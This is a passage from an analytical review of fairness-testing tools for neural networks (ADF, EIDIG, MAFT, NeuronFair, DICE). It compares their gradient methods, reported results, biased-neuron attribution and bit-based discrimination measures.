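Both are multiples of ∇z, so they are multiples of each other. For y = 1 the second equation becomes ∇J = −∇p / p, and for y = 0 it becomes ∇J = ∇p / (1 − p). If q stands for the probability of label y, both cases reduce to

∇J = −∇q / q

This also holds for networks with more than two labels, since the loss is always −log q.

In the earlier savings example, the man with savings of 6 has an approval probability of 0.924 and an output gradient of 0.070. Dividing the gradient by the probability and reversing the sign gives a loss gradient of −0.076. For the woman, whose probability is 0.818 and output gradient is 0.149, the same calculation gives −0.182. ADF raises the loss and EIDIG lowers the probability, so both tools lower savings by 1.

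The global phase uses only the signs of the gradient, so switching from the loss to the output cannot improve the direction of a single step. The switch can have a small effect once momentum adds up gradients from several steps, because the factor 1/q changes between steps. In a two-label network, q is at least 0.5 for the chosen label, so this factor stays between 1 and 2. The local phase adds up the gradient sizes of the two members, and the switch can change their relative weight by at most a factor of two.

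Misclassified seeds are a possible exception. If ADF's code uses the true label, ADF would step in the wrong direction from these seeds, while EIDIG avoids this by following the label that the network currently predicts. That gain would come from the choice of label, not from differentiating the output.

Wang and colleagues plotted gradients from the tools in two dimensions and found that ADF's clearly deviated from EIDIG's. They gave the switch from loss to output as the reason. The plotted gradients can differ even though their directions are equivalent, because the formula multiplies every gradient by −1/q. This moves the points to the opposite side of the plot and up to twice as far out, but does not affect which attributes to change.

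### When the gradient disappears

As the network becomes certain of its current label, q approaches 1 and both gradients shrink towards zero, because both contain the factor 1 − q. EIDIG's gradient is therefore no better than ADF's for a seed on which the network is very confident. The gradients behave differently only when q approaches 0, meaning that the network confidently rejects label y. The output gradient then also vanishes, while the loss gradient approaches −∇z. In a search that follows the predicted label, q never approaches 0.

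A gradient of a billionth can guide the search as well as a gradient of one, because the global phase uses only its sign and the local phase divides by the total. The search stalls when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid becomes exactly 1 at a score of about 17, and both gradients are then zero for every attribute. The search stays in place for all ten rounds, and momentum cannot help because there are no earlier gradients to add. For negative scores, the gradient doesn't round to zero until about −87, because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1. In a loan network with a single output, the search could therefore stall for confidently approved applicants at much less extreme scores than for confidently rejected ones.

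Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the problem on an image classifier. The loss gradient was zero for almost every input value, so a standard attack failed and the classifier looked robust. Dividing the scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, made the attack much more effective. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) recommends another remedy for ordinary classifiers, which is to differentiate the score z. In fairness testing, this would keep the gradient's direction and remove the factor that vanishes. It would not help where ∇z is also zero, for example where every neuron in a hidden layer outputs zero and small changes to the input have no effect.

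### How much EIDIG gained

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang report that EIDIG found 19.11% more discriminatory instances than the best existing method and ran about 2.2 times as fast (a speed-up of 121.49%). Like ADF's experiments, theirs used 1,000 seeds and then 1,000 local attempts around each success. Two later studies reran both tools with these settings.

| Study | Instances found by EIDIG relative to ADF | Speed of EIDIG relative to ADF |
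|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and Zhang | 19% more | 2.2 times |
| Wang and colleagues | About 2% more | About 2 times |
| Quan and colleagues | 3% more | 3.5 times |

The second row is approximate because it is calculated from Wang and colleagues' averages for MAFT against each tool. They found no statistically significant difference in the number of instances between ADF, EIDIG and MAFT. Their study isn't fully independent, because EIDIG's first author helped refine the experiments.

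The third row comes from *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Over 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, EIDIG found an average of 145,420 instances in 11,457 seconds, and ADF found 140,958 in 40,573 seconds. The speed in the table compares these total times. EIDIG found more instances than ADF in all but three combinations, which were all on LSAC, a dataset of law students. For gender on LSAC, ADF found 77,172 instances and EIDIG found 30,371.

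The evidence supports the speed-up well but mostly doesn't support the gain in instances. This is roughly what one would expect from the changes. Reusing gradients saves time in the local phase, where both tools make most of their attempts. The speed-up is less than fivefold in all three studies, perhaps because each attempt still includes a discrimination check that takes as long as before.

Wang and colleagues also timed the computation of single gradients and found EIDIG noticeably faster than ADF, because EIDIG does not backpropagate through the loss. By the formula above, this saves only one division per gradient, which is negligible next to the thousands of multiplications in the rest of the network. The measured difference is probably due to software overhead, which matters a lot in networks this small.

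The reruns don't switch the three changes on and off one at a time, but Quan and colleagues have two results that help to separate them. In one experiment they fixed the number of starting instances for the local phase:

| Starting instances × local attempts | EIDIG | ADF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 15,438 | 17,694 |
| 200 × 500 | 19,332 | 21,623 |
| 400 × 250 | 23,058 | 25,341 |
| 500 × 200 | 24,834 | 27,525 |

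With equal numbers of starts, ADF finds 10% to 15% more instances than EIDIG. This suggests that old gradients make the local search somewhat less accurate, and Wang and colleagues give the same reason for EIDIG's slightly lower success rate in their own tests. The main runs are less consistent. ADF finds more instances per start on Census and LSAC, but EIDIG finds more on German Credit and COMPAS.

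If the local phase is weaker, any gain in instances should come from momentum in the global phase. Quan and colleagues' averages fit this, with 434 successes from up to 1,000 seeds for EIDIG and 361 for ADF, but most of the difference comes from Bank Marketing, where they list 576 for EIDIG and 236 for ADF. That ADF figure is hard to believe, because 236 starts with 1,000 local attempts each can produce at most 236,236 instances, counting the starts themselves, and the same paper reports 236,844 for ADF on that dataset. Without Bank Marketing, the averages are 398 for EIDIG and 392 for ADF. EIDIG is clearly ahead on Census (526 to 429) and slightly behind on the other three datasets.

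Momentum has a better record in adversarial attacks. Croce and Hein ran a standard attack on 43 image classifiers with three step sizes, with and without momentum, and the version that was most often the strongest used momentum. But those attacks can run for hundreds of steps, while the global phase lasts at most ten, so momentum has little time to make a difference.

### Retraining with EIDIG's instances

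Zhang, Zhang and Zhang also report that retraining on EIDIG's instances reduced individual discrimination by 80.03% on average, with a limited loss of accuracy. ADF's average reduction was 57.2%, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference may not be due to better instances.

Quan and colleagues retrained networks on EIDIG's instances for all combinations of protected attributes and then searched them again. Averaged over five datasets, EIDIG found 77% fewer instances after retraining, close to the original claim. ADF found 69% fewer, and Quan and colleagues' own tool, which uses a genetic search, found only 52% fewer. Part of the improvement therefore seems specific to the kind of instance that EIDIG finds. On COMPAS, EIDIG found more instances after retraining (744) than before (257).

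In the same study, Quan and colleagues got better results with a much simpler repair that requires no search. They added a copy of each training record with the protected attribute changed and the label kept. EIDIG then found an average of 840 instances per dataset, compared with 35,179 after retraining on its own instances. This is likely in part because the copies keep real labels and directly train the network to ignore the protected attribute. For the people that EIDIG and ADF generate, a majority vote among several models determines the labels. Ma and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, used logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. If these models learned from the same biased records, the resulting labels can be biased too.

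### MAFT: estimating the gradient from outputs

MAFT measures how the output changes when one attribute changes. If f(x) is the probability that the network gives to its current label, the estimated gradient for attribute i is

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

where h is a small step and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so that only attribute i changes. This is a finite difference, and methods that use it in place of real gradients are called zero-order methods. The error shrinks in proportion to h. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, a step of 0.001 gives 4.001, while the true gradient is 4.

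For an input with 13 attributes, the formula needs 14 runs, one on the original and 13 on the changed versions. Each global step needs gradients for both members of the pair, so it takes 28 runs, and ten steps take 280. In the local phase, 1,000 attempts around one starting instance need at most 200 pairs of gradients, or 5,600 runs. The discrimination checks need additional runs.

Running the versions one after another is slow, so MAFT puts all 13 into a table and sends them through the network as one batch. Wang and colleagues count this as a single pass, and by that count an estimate takes about as much computation as backpropagation. The count is a fair measure of time for a small network on a graphics card, which can process the rows in parallel. But the amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of attributes, and so does the bill if a company charges for each query to its classifier.

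### Choosing the step size

Wang and colleagues tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. At 10⁻⁶ and below, MAFT did significantly worse than ADF. The results were stable above 10⁻⁵, except that the success rate fell noticeably at 10. They recommend h = 1.

Very small steps fail because of rounding. If weekly working hours are stored as 40 in 32-bit arithmetic, the next larger number that can be stored is about 40.000004. Adding 0.000001 leaves the value at 40, so the output stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero.

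A step of 1 suits this search, even though it is large for estimating a gradient, because attributes have whole-number codes and the search also moves in steps of 1. The estimate is the exact effect of raising the attribute by one. In the savings example, going from 6 to 7 raises the man's approval probability by 0.047 and the woman's by 0.107. The true gradients are 0.070 and 0.149, so both estimates are about a third too low, but their signs are right, so MAFT makes the same move as EIDIG. Whole-number steps also suit a real black-box system, which might reject an input of 40.001 working hours.

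### How close MAFT comes to EIDIG

Wang and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients for up to 1,000 records from each dataset. This measure is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was above 0.8 for most combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and most individual values were close to 1. The directions used in the global phase and the probabilities used in the local phase showed a similar pattern. Checking these matters because the search relies on them, and one large entry in a gradient can keep the cosine similarity high even when small entries have the wrong sign.

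The full comparison covered 14 combinations from seven datasets, including health and student records, with three runs each. MAFT found 5.58% more instances than EIDIG but was 15.91% slower. It found 7.92% more instances than ADF and was 70.77% faster. None of the differences in the number of instances was statistically significant, nor was the speed difference between MAFT and EIDIG.

Access to the weights therefore adds very little when searching for discriminatory instances in small networks trained on tables. MAFT also found nearly 15 times as many instances as Aequitas, another black-box tool, so the early black-box tools did poorly on neural networks largely because of how they searched. An outside auditor can collect evidence of discrimination without the weights or activations, though a developer still needs them to identify which neurons are responsible.

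The auditor does need probabilities. If a system returns only "approved" or "rejected", Wang and colleagues suggest assigning the chosen label a probability of 1. They call this a coarse solution, and it would leave most searches without a direction, because the estimated gradient is zero unless changing a single attribute by one flips the decision.

Wang and colleagues also present MAFT as better suited to large networks, but they tested only small fully connected ones. Their widest dataset, a medical survey, has 137 attributes, so MAFT runs the network 138 times per gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and would require 150,529 runs. Backpropagation would still need only one forward pass and one backward pass.

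## NeuronFair: using activation differences to find biased neurons

MAFT can find discriminatory instances from a network's outputs alone, but outputs do not show where in the network the discrimination arises. In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to locate the source and use it to improve the search. Their tool, also called NeuronFair, compares the network's internal activations for the two members of each counterfactual pair and picks out the neurons whose activations differ most. It then searches with the gradients of those neurons, whereas ADF and EIDIG use gradients of the loss or the output. NeuronFair is still a common benchmark. For example, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it, along with ADF and EIDIG, to test repaired networks.

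### Scoring neurons and layers

NeuronFair starts from N ordinary records and pairs each record xᵢ with a copy x′ᵢ whose protected attribute is different. If fₗᵏ(x) is the activation of neuron k in layer l, the neuron's activation difference is

zₗᵏ = (1/N) · Σᵢ |fₗᵏ(xᵢ) − fₗᵏ(x′ᵢ)|

The tool then applies tanh, which maps these averages to the range from 0 to 1. An average of 0.2 stays at about 0.20, 1 becomes 0.76 and 3 becomes 0.995.

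Next, NeuronFair raises a threshold from 0 in steps of 0.005 and records the share of neurons in each layer whose activation difference exceeds it. This gives a falling curve for each layer, and the area under the curve is the layer's bias score. The layer with the highest score is the "most biased layer", and NeuronFair selects biased neurons only from this layer. It selects those whose activation difference exceeds the threshold where the curve meets the line y = x, which is where the share of neurons above the threshold equals the threshold.

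Here is an invented layer of four neurons and two pairs, with the man's activation first and the woman's second.

| Neuron | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Average difference | After tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| C | 1.2, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| D | 3.0, 3.0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The curve is at 75% up to a threshold of 0.20, at 50% up to 0.54 and at 25% up to 0.80. It meets y = x at 0.50, so A and B, whose activation differences are above 0.50, are the biased neurons. D is the most active neuron but does not respond to gender. B responds in opposite directions in the two pairs, and both changes count because the method takes absolute values.

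The area under this curve is 0.38, which is also the average of the four numbers in the last column. These are always equal, apart from rounding to the step size, because each neuron adds an equal share to the curve's height from 0 up to its own value. So the layer score is the average normalised difference, and the curve is needed only to choose the threshold.

Both the score and the choice of neurons depend on the scale of the activations. The hidden neurons in these networks replace negative values with zero and pass positive ones on unchanged, so if we multiply C's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network gives the same output for every input. But C's average difference rises from 0.2 to 2, or 0.96 after tanh. The layer score rises to 0.58 and the threshold moves to about 0.54, so C is now classed as biased and B no longer is. Ordinary training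 does not keep neurons on a common scale, so comparisons between neurons or layers are uncertain.

### Searching from a hidden layer

NeuronFair keeps the two phases of ADF and also takes its seeds from clusters of the training data. Its main change is the function it differentiates. For one pair, leaving out the averaging over records, this is

J = −Σₖ mₖ · fᵏ(x′) · log fᵏ(x)

where mₖ is 1 for the neurons in use and 0 for the rest of the layer. The search changes the input to raise J. The formula is a cross-entropy loss with the counterfactual's activations in place of the correct label.

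Zheng and colleagues intend this to increase the activation differences of the biased neurons, but the printed formula does not always do so. In pair 1, neuron B has an activation of 0.9 for the man and 0.2 for the woman. With the man as x, B contributes −0.2 × log 0.9 = 0.02 to J. If the search lowers his activation to 0.2, the contribution rises to 0.32, although the two activations no longer differ. The logarithm is also undefined when a neuron's activation is zero, so working code needs some adjustment for that case.

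To make the search more varied, NeuronFair adds a random 5% of the layer's neurons to the biased ones and redraws this random set at intervals. For gender, the most biased layer of the census network has 32 neurons, so 5% is one or two. NeuronFair already counts 24 of the 32 as biased, so most draws add no new neurons.

In the global phase, NeuronFair computes a gradient of J at each member of the pair, adds the two gradients, and moves every unprotected attribute by 1 in the direction of the sum. When the two gradients for an attribute have opposite signs, ADF leaves the attribute alone, while NeuronFair follows the larger gradient. NeuronFair also uses momentum, but keeps only a tenth of the previous total each round, compared with half in EIDIG, so a gradient from two rounds ago has a hundredth of its original weight.

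Like ADF's, the local phase is more likely to change attributes with small gradients, but it calculates the probabilities differently. Suppose the summed gradients of three attributes are 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so their inverses are 100, 10 and 1. ADF divides each inverse by the total, which gives probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. NeuronFair uses the softmax function, which exponentiates the inverses before dividing, and the first attribute gets almost 100%. When gradients are this small, the local search would therefore change the same attribute repeatedly. Another problem is that NeuronFair adds the two people's gradients before taking the absolute value. An attribute that strongly affects them in opposite directions can therefore have a sum near zero, and the search then treats it as the safest one to change.

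Zheng and colleagues argue that starting from a hidden layer shortens the path back to the input, which makes vanishing gradients less likely and saves time. The claim about vanishing gradients is plausible, because an output gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident, and a loss on a hidden layer bypasses the output. The gradient can still vanish if the chosen neurons are all inactive, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often either problem occurred.

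Starting at the second hidden layer should save little time. Of the census network's 3,556 connection weights, 2,880 lie between the input and that layer, so at most 19% of the multiplications are avoided. Software overhead may matter more, as it probably did when Wang and colleagues timed ADF's and EIDIG's gradients.

The shorter path also has a drawback, because J does not include the network's decision. While EIDIG's gradient points towards the decision boundary, NeuronFair's points towards inputs where certain neurons activate differently, which helps only if those differences affect the output.

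### Results on tabular data

Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronFair on five tabular datasets. The networks for COMPAS and MEPS, a medical survey, had eight hidden layers, and the others had five. The table gives the number of discriminatory instances found, with success rates in brackets.

| Dataset and protected attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 33,365 (16.4%) | 57,386 (27.2%) | 122,370 (28.2%) |
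| Census, race | 57,716 (23.3%) | 88,650 (32.8%) | 172,995 (34.2%) |
| Census, age | 188,057 (46.9%) | 251,156 (48.7%) | 358,201 (49.4%) |
| Credit, gender | 57,386 (15.4%) | 64,075 (17.2%) | 68,218 (36.6%) |
| Credit, age | 236,551 (58.7%) | 239,107 (59.4%) | 255,971 (63.4%) |
| Bank, age | 167,361 (30.8%) | 197,341 (36.3%) | 302,821 (47.8%) |
| COMPAS, race | 12,335 (2.2%) | 13,451 (2.3%) | 11,232 (1.6%) |
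| MEPS, gender | 77,794 (16.4%) | 101,132 (21.3%) | 130,898 (27.9%) |

NeuronFair found the most instances in seven of the eight cases. Its total across the columns is 41% higher than EIDIG's and 71% higher than ADF's. The abstract's figure of 5.84 times as many instances is the average of four comparisons, including 13.5 times as many as Aequitas and 6.8 times as many as Symbolic Generation (SG).

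On COMPAS, NeuronFair did worse than both other gradient tools. Zheng and colleagues suspect the data's encoding, which spreads each record over 400 columns, mostly zeros, with a 1 for each category that applies. They did not test this, but network depth alone can't explain the result, since NeuronFair did well on MEPS with the same network design. The encoding also makes the generated instances doubtful, because changing a 0 to a 1 can put a person in two categories of the same attribute, and clipping doesn't prevent this.

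Almost all of NeuronFair's gain over EIDIG comes from the global phase, where it averaged 866 successes to EIDIG's 609. In the local phase, Zheng and colleagues gave the tools the same starting instances, and NeuronFair found only 2.9% more discriminatory instances than EIDIG around each one. So once the search was among discriminatory instances, the biased neurons guided it hardly any better than the network's output did.

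The number of rounds may explain part of the global gain. NeuronFair searches for up to 40 rounds from each seed, while ADF's original limit is ten. Zheng and colleagues state both that every baseline used its own published settings and that all the methods used the same settings, so it is unclear how many rounds the baselines had. The effect could be large. At the discrimination rates measured by sampling these networks, 40 random draws per seed would succeed for about 69% of seeds for gender on Census, 98% for race on Census and 43% for age on Bank Marketing. NeuronFair succeeded for 86%, 96% and 99.9%. Its guidance clearly helped on Bank Marketing, but random draws might have done as well for race on Census.

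NeuronFair was the fastest tool in all eight cases. It took an average of 150 seconds to find 1,000 instances, against 189 for EIDIG and 303 for ADF. NeuronFair therefore took 79.32% of EIDIG's time, a speed-up of 26%. The headline speed-up of 534.56% is again an average over all four baselines, and the other three speed-ups are 102% over ADF, 284% over Aequitas and 1,727% over SG. Most of the average comes from SG, the slowest tool.

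To check that the instances were not all alike, Zheng and colleagues ran NeuronFair and ADF from the same ten starting points and measured how much of each tool's output lay close to the other's. At small distances, the share of ADF's instances close to NeuronFair's was 1.38 times the share of NeuronFair's close to ADF's. At larger distances, the ratio approached 1. This is a modest advantage for NeuronFair, and they do not report the same comparison with EIDIG.

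They also retrained each network on 10% of the instances from each tool. With NeuronFair's instances, the sampled discrimination rate fell by 87.24% on average, compared with 84.49% for EIDIG, 83.30% for ADF and 81.18% for Aequitas. These averages pool the rates, so the German Credit network for age, with a starting rate of 30.90%, dominates them. Giving each case equal weight lowers NeuronFair's figure to 83.6%.

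Even Aequitas, the weakest search, produced useful training data. For gender on Census, retraining on 10% of its instances, about 200, cut the rate from 2.88% to 0.45%. NeuronFair supplied about 12,200 instances, roughly sixty times as many, and the rate fell to 0.19%. As with ADF, the paper doesn't report the accuracy of the retrained tabular networks, so the effect of retraining on accuracy is unknown.

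### The layer score as a measure of discrimination

Zheng and colleagues propose the highest layer score as a quick substitute for the sampled discrimination rate. For each of five combinations of dataset and protected attribute, they calculated both measures for the original network and the five retrained ones. The two measures ranked the six networks in the same order in every combination, which is surprising because some of the rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points.

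The agreement breaks down between combinations:

| Network | Sampled discrimination rate | Highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Census, gender, original | 2.88% | 0.751 |
| Credit, gender, original | 5.16% | 0.631 |
| Census, age, retrained with NeuronFair | 3.30% | 0.108 |

The German Credit network discriminates by gender more often than the census network but has a lower score. The retrained census network discriminates by age slightly more often than the original does by gender, yet its score is a seventh as high. The score may be useful for tracking one network through a repair, but a score of 0.75 does not by itself show how often a network discriminates.

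Zheng and colleagues also see an advantage in the score varying more between networks than the sampled rate does, but this difference means little because the two measures use different scales. They add that the score takes less computation, but their formula counts only the work of building the curves. It omits the earlier step of running the network on many counterfactual pairs, which measuring the sampled rate also requires.

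### Changing gender in a face image

A photograph has no gender column to flip, so Zheng and colleagues use an adversarial perturbation instead. They start from a face detector, a network that decides whether an image contains a face. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep the detector's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and train new layers on top of them to classify gender or race.
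2. Use the fast gradient sign method to change the pixels of a face until this classifier gives a different label. Treat the result as the same person with a different gender or race.
3. Use the biased neurons to find a further perturbation that makes the detector treat the two images differently. If it finds a face in only one of them, the pair counts as discriminatory.

The problem is in step 2, because changing a classifier's label does not change the apparent gender of a face. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained separate networks to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. They then flipped many of the labels by making changes to the photographs that were too small for people to see. One such change switched a label from "young" to "old", and another switched the label of a man from "female" to "male".

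Such a change could also affect the face detector directly. Rozsa and colleagues found that most perturbations aimed at one attribute did not affect the separate networks for other attributes, but they warned of side effects when attributes share a representation. In NeuronFair's design, the detector and the gender classifier share all their convolutional layers, so a perturbation that alters those layers enough to flip the gender label may well disturb face detection too, whatever the person's gender.

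Zheng and colleagues do not report an obvious control, which would be to add noise of the same size that leaves the gender label unchanged and count how often the detector's decision flips. They accept that changing one attribute may also change another, but expect the effect to be too small to matter.

On a set of 60,000 celebrity faces and 60,000 images without faces, NeuronFair found 10,578 discriminatory instances for gender, compared with 2,895 for EIDIG and 1,087 for ADF. For race, it found 51,529, compared with 25,180 for EIDIG and 11,908 for ADF. On a smaller set, NeuronFair, EIDIG and ADF found 3,950, 1,105 and 1,204 for gender, and 5,457, 5,304 and 2,269 for race, respectively.

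The search started from each face and stopped at its first success, so the 51,529 instances mean that it succeeded on about 86% of the celebrity faces. Although the detector was 99.83% accurate on ordinary images, a failure rate of 86% under deliberate perturbation is typical of adversarial attacks and may have nothing to do with race. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the search succeeds more easily for race than for gender because it can manipulate skin colour, but they offer no evidence that their small pixel changes alter the apparent skin colour.

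Retraining on NeuronFair's instances reduced the highest layer score by an average of 53.77%, compared with 10.90% for EIDIG and 8.06% for ADF. Face detection rates fell by less than one percentage point. However, the layer score averages the activation differences that NeuronFair's search targets, so this comparison favours NeuronFair. The experiment would be more convincing if it had also tested the retrained detectors on real faces from each group.

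A generative model can come closer to changing the attribute itself. *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepFAIT, a tool that uses CycleGAN. CycleGAN trains one network to turn, say, Caucasian faces into African ones and another to do the reverse, and penalises them if converting a face there and back fails to restore it. A person can see the change, so a difference in the decision is easier to connect with race. The generator may also change other features, such as hair or lighting.

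### Do the biased neurons cause the biased decisions?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these neurons cause the discrimination, in addition to using them as a guide. Their main experiment uses the census network for gender, where NeuronFair marks 24 of the 32 neurons in the second hidden layer as biased. They count a neuron as covered when its normalised activation for an instance is above 0.5. NeuronFair's discriminatory instances covered all 24 neurons, EIDIG's 18 and ADF's 15. They give this as the reason NeuronFair finds more discrimination.

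But NeuronFair chose these neurons and then used their gradients to search for inputs, so good coverage shows at most that the search reached the neurons it targeted. EIDIG and ADF found thousands of discriminatory instances without covering all 24 neurons.

The sample sizes also differed, because each sample was 10% of a tool's instances, or about 12,200 for NeuronFair, 5,700 for EIDIG and 3,300 for ADF. If the test counts a neuron as covered when any instance in the sample activates it, larger samples will tend to cover more neurons. The coverage figures are in the same order as the sample sizes.

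The other result of this experiment is that the generated inputs that were *not* discriminatory covered none of the 24 neurons. This is hard to reconcile with how NeuronFair chose the neurons, though it would otherwise be strong evidence of a link. The share of neurons above the threshold must equal the threshold, so 24 neurons out of 32 imply a threshold of about 0.75. Each of the 24 therefore changes by an average of about 1 or more when gender changes in ordinary records. Most ordinary records are probably not discriminatory, since only 2.88% of random inputs to this network are, so these neurons must be active for many people whom the network treats the same regardless of gender. The result may depend on how Zheng and colleagues normalised the activations or combined them across inputs.

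A better test is to switch the neurons off. Zheng and colleagues state in their introduction that setting them to zero reduces discrimination, but this is a single sentence with no numbers or description of an experiment. Even if true, it would not show much without a control. If all 32 neurons in the layer are zero, every later layer receives the same input for everyone, so the network gives everyone the same decision and discrimination disappears. Zeroing any 24 of them brings the network much closer to that result. A useful experiment would compare zeroing the biased neurons with zeroing random sets of the same size, and report accuracy as well. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports both accuracy and discrimination for networks with a single neuron switched off.

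Zheng and colleagues also observe that the same neurons tend to respond strongly in different pairs. In the first hidden layer, this happens because changing gender from 0 to 1 changes a neuron's weighted sum by exactly its gender weight, whoever the person is. Neurons with large gender weights will therefore respond for nearly everyone, including people whose decision stays the same.

The later weights determine how much that response affects the score. Suppose the four neurons in the invented layer feed directly into the output, with weights of 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 2 for C. In pair 1, changing gender shifts the score by 0 through A, 0.07 through B and 0.4 through C. C contributes most to the difference in the score, but NeuronFair would flag A and B.

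Responses can also cancel out. If changing gender raises one neuron by 1 and lowers another by 1, and the output adds them with equal weights, both neurons respond strongly but the score does not change. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe this kind of case, where two tasks use the same features but combine them differently. They froze the features of networks trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race. They concluded that success on this test does not establish that the original network uses race in its predictions. Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they built a gender classifier on their face detector. The classifier's accuracy of 92.80% on the celebrity faces shows that the detector's features contain information about gender, but not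 that the detector relies on it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though they revealed little about the count. Selecting neurons only by how much their activations reveal about an attribute can therefore include neurons that do not affect the output and miss others that do.

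Still, a strong response to a protected attribute is a reasonable cause for suspicion. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied the frozen-feature test to networks for X-rays, eye images and skin images. It found substantial information about age, race and sex in their features, along with unequal performance across groups. A network also can't discriminate by gender, in the sense used here, without responding to it, because a pair can get different decisions only if at least one neuron in every hidden layer responds to the change. But activation differences can't separate the neurons that carry the effect to the decision from the others that respond.

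DeepFAIT improves the criterion by taking the network's decision into account. It splits the counterfactual pairs by whether the label flips, and tests whether a neuron's activation differences are distributed differently in the two groups. In the last hidden layer of a face recognition network, this flagged 3,471 of 4,096 neurons for race and 3,272 for gender. Most were only weakly related to the flips, and a few were strongly related. With enough pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the effect size is more informative than the number of neurons flagged. The test is also correlational, so a flagged neuron may not contribute to the flips.

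In *RUNNER*, Li, Cao and colleagues remove a neuron by setting its weights to zero, then score it by the square of the resulting change in the gap between two groups' average outputs. Doing this for every neuron is slow, so they estimate each change by multiplying the weights by the gradient of the gap. In the invented layer above, A would score zero however strongly it responds, because it has no effect on the output. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and removing a neuron is often a large one. The method also treats neurons one at a time, so it can miss a neuron whose effect appears only when others are absent.

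*Neuron Shapley* (2020) addresses that last problem by scoring each neuron's contribution while accounting for its interactions with other neurons. In a face recognition network biased against Black women, it attributed the disparity to only a few neurons.

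## DICE: measuring discrimination in bits and intervening on neurons

To find out whether a neuron affects a decision, a tester has to change the neuron and observe the output. DICE does this one neuron at a time. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues presented it at ICSE 2023 in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, along with a new measure of how much a network discriminates against one person. Earlier tools can quickly collect tens of thousands of discriminatory instances, but they record only that a label changed, so a developer can't tell which cases are worst.

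### Discrimination in bits

DICE takes one person's unprotected attributes and runs the network on all m combinations of protected values. It then sorts the m probability scores into groups, so that no two scores in a group differ by more than a tolerance of 0.025. If the protected attributes make no difference, there is only one group. The more groups there are, the more the score reveals about the protected attributes. Monjezi and colleagues call this quantitative individual discrimination (QID) and measure it in bits. If there are k groups and group i contains nᵢ combinations, the two versions of the measure are

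Q₁ = log₂ m − Σᵢ (nᵢ/m) · log₂ nᵢ (Shannon entropy)

Q∞ = log₂ k (min-entropy)

Picking out one of m equally likely possibilities takes log₂ m bits, so telling two apart takes one bit. Someone who knows the score only has to choose among the nᵢ combinations in its group, which takes log₂ nᵢ bits. Q₁ is the average reduction in bits from knowing the score.

The paper's example has two sexes, two races and four age bands, which makes 16 combinations, or 4 bits. It compares four people:

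| Person | Sizes of the score groups | Shannon | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | Sixteen groups of 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| D | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.875 bits | 2.32 bits |

C's score might depend only on age. D's score depends on race for half of the combinations and on race, sex and age for the rest. After seeing D's score, an average of 8/16 × 3 + 4/16 × 2 + 2/16 × 1 = 2.125 bits are still missing, so the score reveals 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 bits.

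Shannon entropy ranks C as the worse case because it weights each group by its size. Half of D's combinations share a single score, which reveals only one bit. Min-entropy ranks D as worse because it depends only on the number of groups. It measures how much the score helps someone who gets one guess at the combination. Each group adds nᵢ/16 × 1/nᵢ = 1/16 to the chance of guessing right, so the chance is 4/16 for C and 5/16 for D, compared with 1/16 for a blind guess. Monjezi and colleagues prefer min-entropy because they consider D's pattern more subtle and more significant, which is a judgement that the mathematics doesn't settle.

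Neither version accounts for the decision threshold or the distance between groups. Ten groups with scores spread between 0.70 and 0.95 give 3.3 bits under min-entropy, although everyone is approved. If race alone moves an applicant's score from 0.95 to 0.05, the two resulting groups give only 1 bit. Monjezi and colleagues also state that zero bits means no individual discrimination, but scores of 0.49 and 0.51 fall into one group and lead to opposite decisions. Bits measure how finely the network distinguishes between combinations of protected attributes, which is related to harm but can be a poor guide to it.

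### Searching for more groups

DICE's search aims to raise the number of groups. Like ADF, it clusters the training data and starts from a real record. The global phase then runs for up to ten rounds:

1. Run the network on all m versions of the person and group the scores.
2. Take two random members of the largest group and compute the gradient of the loss at each.
3. Choose unprotected attributes on which the two gradients have the same sign, and move each by 1 in that direction.
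4. If the number of groups has gone up, start a local search from here. Do the same if the number is unchanged but the groups are further apart.

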